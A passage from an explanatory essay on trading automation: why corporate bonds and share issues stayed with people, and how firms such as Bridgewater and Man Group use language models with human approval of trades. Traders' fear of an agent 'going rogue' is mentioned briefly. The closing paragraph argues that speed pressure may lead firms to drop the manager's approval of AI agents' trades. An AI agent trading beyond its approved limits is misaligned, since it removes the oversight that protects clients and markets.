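Trading also gives unusually quick and plentiful feedback. A program that trades 10,000 times a day can measure within minutes whether most of its trades made money. A pension fund manager who changes strategy once a year gets only ten results in ten years, each affected by luck. This difference is consistent with machines taking over quoting and timing before they chose investments. It does little to explain when automation happened, though, because a specialist in 1970 also learned quickly whether a trade had gone well.

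### Where people kept the decisions

Markets that automated late help to separate these explanations. Corporate bonds are the obvious example of a market where trading is slow. A large company may have one main class of shares but dozens of different bonds, many of which don't trade at all on a given day. A computer can't match a seller with a buyer when there is no buyer, so investors have long relied on dealers who buy bonds for their own account and look for buyers later. Since the early 2000s, investors have been able to ask several dealers for a price electronically. Dealers' programs now answer many of the smaller requests, while people still handle the largest trades.

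Low volume, high stakes and dealers' interests would each explain this pattern equally well. In *Buy-side traders say AI's promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility*, Barnes (2026) reports on a panel of bond traders from large investment firms, who emphasised their duty to clients and warned that it must limit how far they automate.

European government bonds are a better test because investors trade them in huge amounts. PERC's *Trading at the Speed of Light*, a review of MacKenzie's book of that name, reports that these bonds have little or no high-frequency trading, though much of the trading is electronic. High-frequency firms dominate futures trading in Europe, so machines trade futures on German government bonds at great speed, while dealers still handle most trading in the bonds themselves.

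In *Why hasn't high-frequency trading swept the board?*, MacKenzie, Hardie and colleagues (2021) use interviews with 321 participants to trace the difference to how each market is organised. Fast programs do well in open, anonymous order books, where anyone can trade with anyone. Other markets separate dealers from clients, and a client has to ask a dealer for a price, so a fast newcomer has no obvious way in, however good its program is.

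Volume may still play some part, because futures trading is concentrated in one contract while a government's debt is split among many bonds. But it can hardly be the whole explanation, because many shares that trade far less than German bonds have fast electronic markets.

New share issues have stayed with people even longer. When a company first sells shares to the public, its bankers spend days or weeks asking investors how much they would buy and at what price, then advise the company on a price and decide who gets the shares. The stakes are high, there is no hurry, and the bankers earn large fees, so all the main explanations predict that people will keep this job. Google sold $1.67 billion of shares through an online auction in 2004, which shows that automation is technically possible, but few large companies have copied it. Bankers had an obvious reason to discourage auctions, but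 companies may also value bankers' help in finding investors who will keep the shares.

### What firms give AI agents

Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, are too slow for the fastest trading. Ten microseconds can decide a race between high-frequency firms, and a model that answers in half a second takes 50,000 times that long. Firms therefore use specialised chips for the fastest trading and language models to help find useful signals in messy data such as satellite images, according to McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*.

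Lyudvig (2026) reports in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* that almost half of the firms in a survey regularly use generative AI. Mannix (2026) says in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* that better mathematics has made LLMs plausible helpers in research. Lipsky (2026) reports in *How Quoniam boosted its sentiment strategy by adding an LLM* that the asset manager uses one to score the forward-looking parts of news stories.

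Two other accounts give more detail on who decides what: Robinson's *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (2026) and *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from the University of Texas's McCombs business school.

| Firm | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater | Suggests research questions and trades | Choose what to investigate; a portfolio manager approves each suggested trade |
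| Man Group | Drafts the reasons for trades and flags oddities in data | Decide what to trade |
| Redding Ridge, part of Apollo | Prepares portfolios of 200 to 400 loans in minutes instead of days | Finish the last 10% to 20% |
| Coatue | Helps collect, filter and translate news | Judge what the news means for the portfolio |

Most of these tasks are easy to check and easy to undo. Citadel Securities uses AI even further from the market, to flag internal projects that may run into trouble. In a test on past data, 18 of 100 flagged projects got worse within three months, compared with 10 of 100 unflagged ones. The other 82 flagged projects did not get worse in that time. That many false alarms is acceptable if each one leads to an unnecessary meeting, but not if it leads to a lost trade.

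This looks much more like automation ordered by stakes than anything in the earlier history of automated trading. Speed could also explain it, if firms gave language models slow jobs because the models can't do fast ones. Decisions that are both slow and important, such as what a fund should own, can separate the two explanations. A language model has plenty of time for those decisions, yet Bridgewater still requires a manager's approval. The stakes and the firm's duty to its clients can explain that requirement, but speed can't.

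*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), from the Dutch financial regulator AFM, reports much the same. Machine learning is widespread in algorithmic trading, and people usually design the approvals it has to pass, but fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread. CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes some institutions' interest in networks of agents that would make investment decisions continuously, and argues for human oversight because AI is least reliable when markets are under the most stress.

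Scoring one news headline is a low-stakes task, but the total effect can be large when many firms' programs score the same headline and trade on the result. In April 2025 a false post on X, from an account with just over 1,100 followers, said that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. According to AFM, the S&P 500 went from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4% within minutes, then lost the gain when the White House denied the story. People believed the post too, so programs weren't solely responsible.

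Professional traders doubt that agents will replace them soon. St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* reported in November 2026 that they cited the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships. In the same month, the deputy investment chief of the asset manager Acadian described AI-driven execution with human oversight in Lyudvig's *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (2026).

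Eden Simmer, who runs equity trading at the investment firm Pimco, says in The TRADE's *Human traders remain relevant in an AI-driven world, experts say* that in very volatile markets "you shut the machine off and you go to the human". That may be right for one large investor, but the results were bad when many firms shut off their machines at the same time in the Flash Crash.

These traders know the work well, but they also have jobs to protect, as the floor members did. The optimists have interests too. Alex Svanevik, who runs the cryptocurrency data firm Nansen, expects trading through agents to be normal by 2028, according to *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026). If ownership matters as much as it did in the 1980s, agents may well take over first in markets such as cryptocurrency, where few established traders can object.

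### Whether anyone could have gone slowly

Once its rivals were fast, a single market maker had little chance to choose what to automate first based on the stakes. Suppose a firm earns $10,000 a day from ordinary customers and loses $4,000 on stale quotes. When faster rivals arrive, its losses on stale quotes rise to $12,000, so it loses $2,000 a day overall while it carefully tests its own program. It can quote wider spreads to cover the loss, but then its customers will go to the faster firms.

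An exchange could automate gradually because it set the rules for everyone who traded there. On the Pacific Coast, Lupien raised SCOREX's limit from 99 shares to 1,099 in steps. The same limit applied to everyone on the floor, so nobody lost business to a faster colleague there. Taiwan's batch auctions also kept traders from having to compete on speed. Gradual automation was harder for an exchange with close rivals, and it would have made investors wait longer for cheaper trading.

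Firms that had to compete on speed could still limit their trading. A program can check its total position before each order, although the slight delay might cause the firm to lose some races. The market access rule later removed most of the advantage of skipping such checks. Knight could have added an automatic stop before its failure without giving up its business.

Firms that use AI agents are not yet under the same pressure. A portfolio manager who takes an hour to approve a trade loses little if rival managers also take an hour. But if rivals' agents start trading on a court ruling within a minute, the price will have moved before the manager finishes reading the ruling, and the firm will have a good reason to stop requiring the manager's approval.
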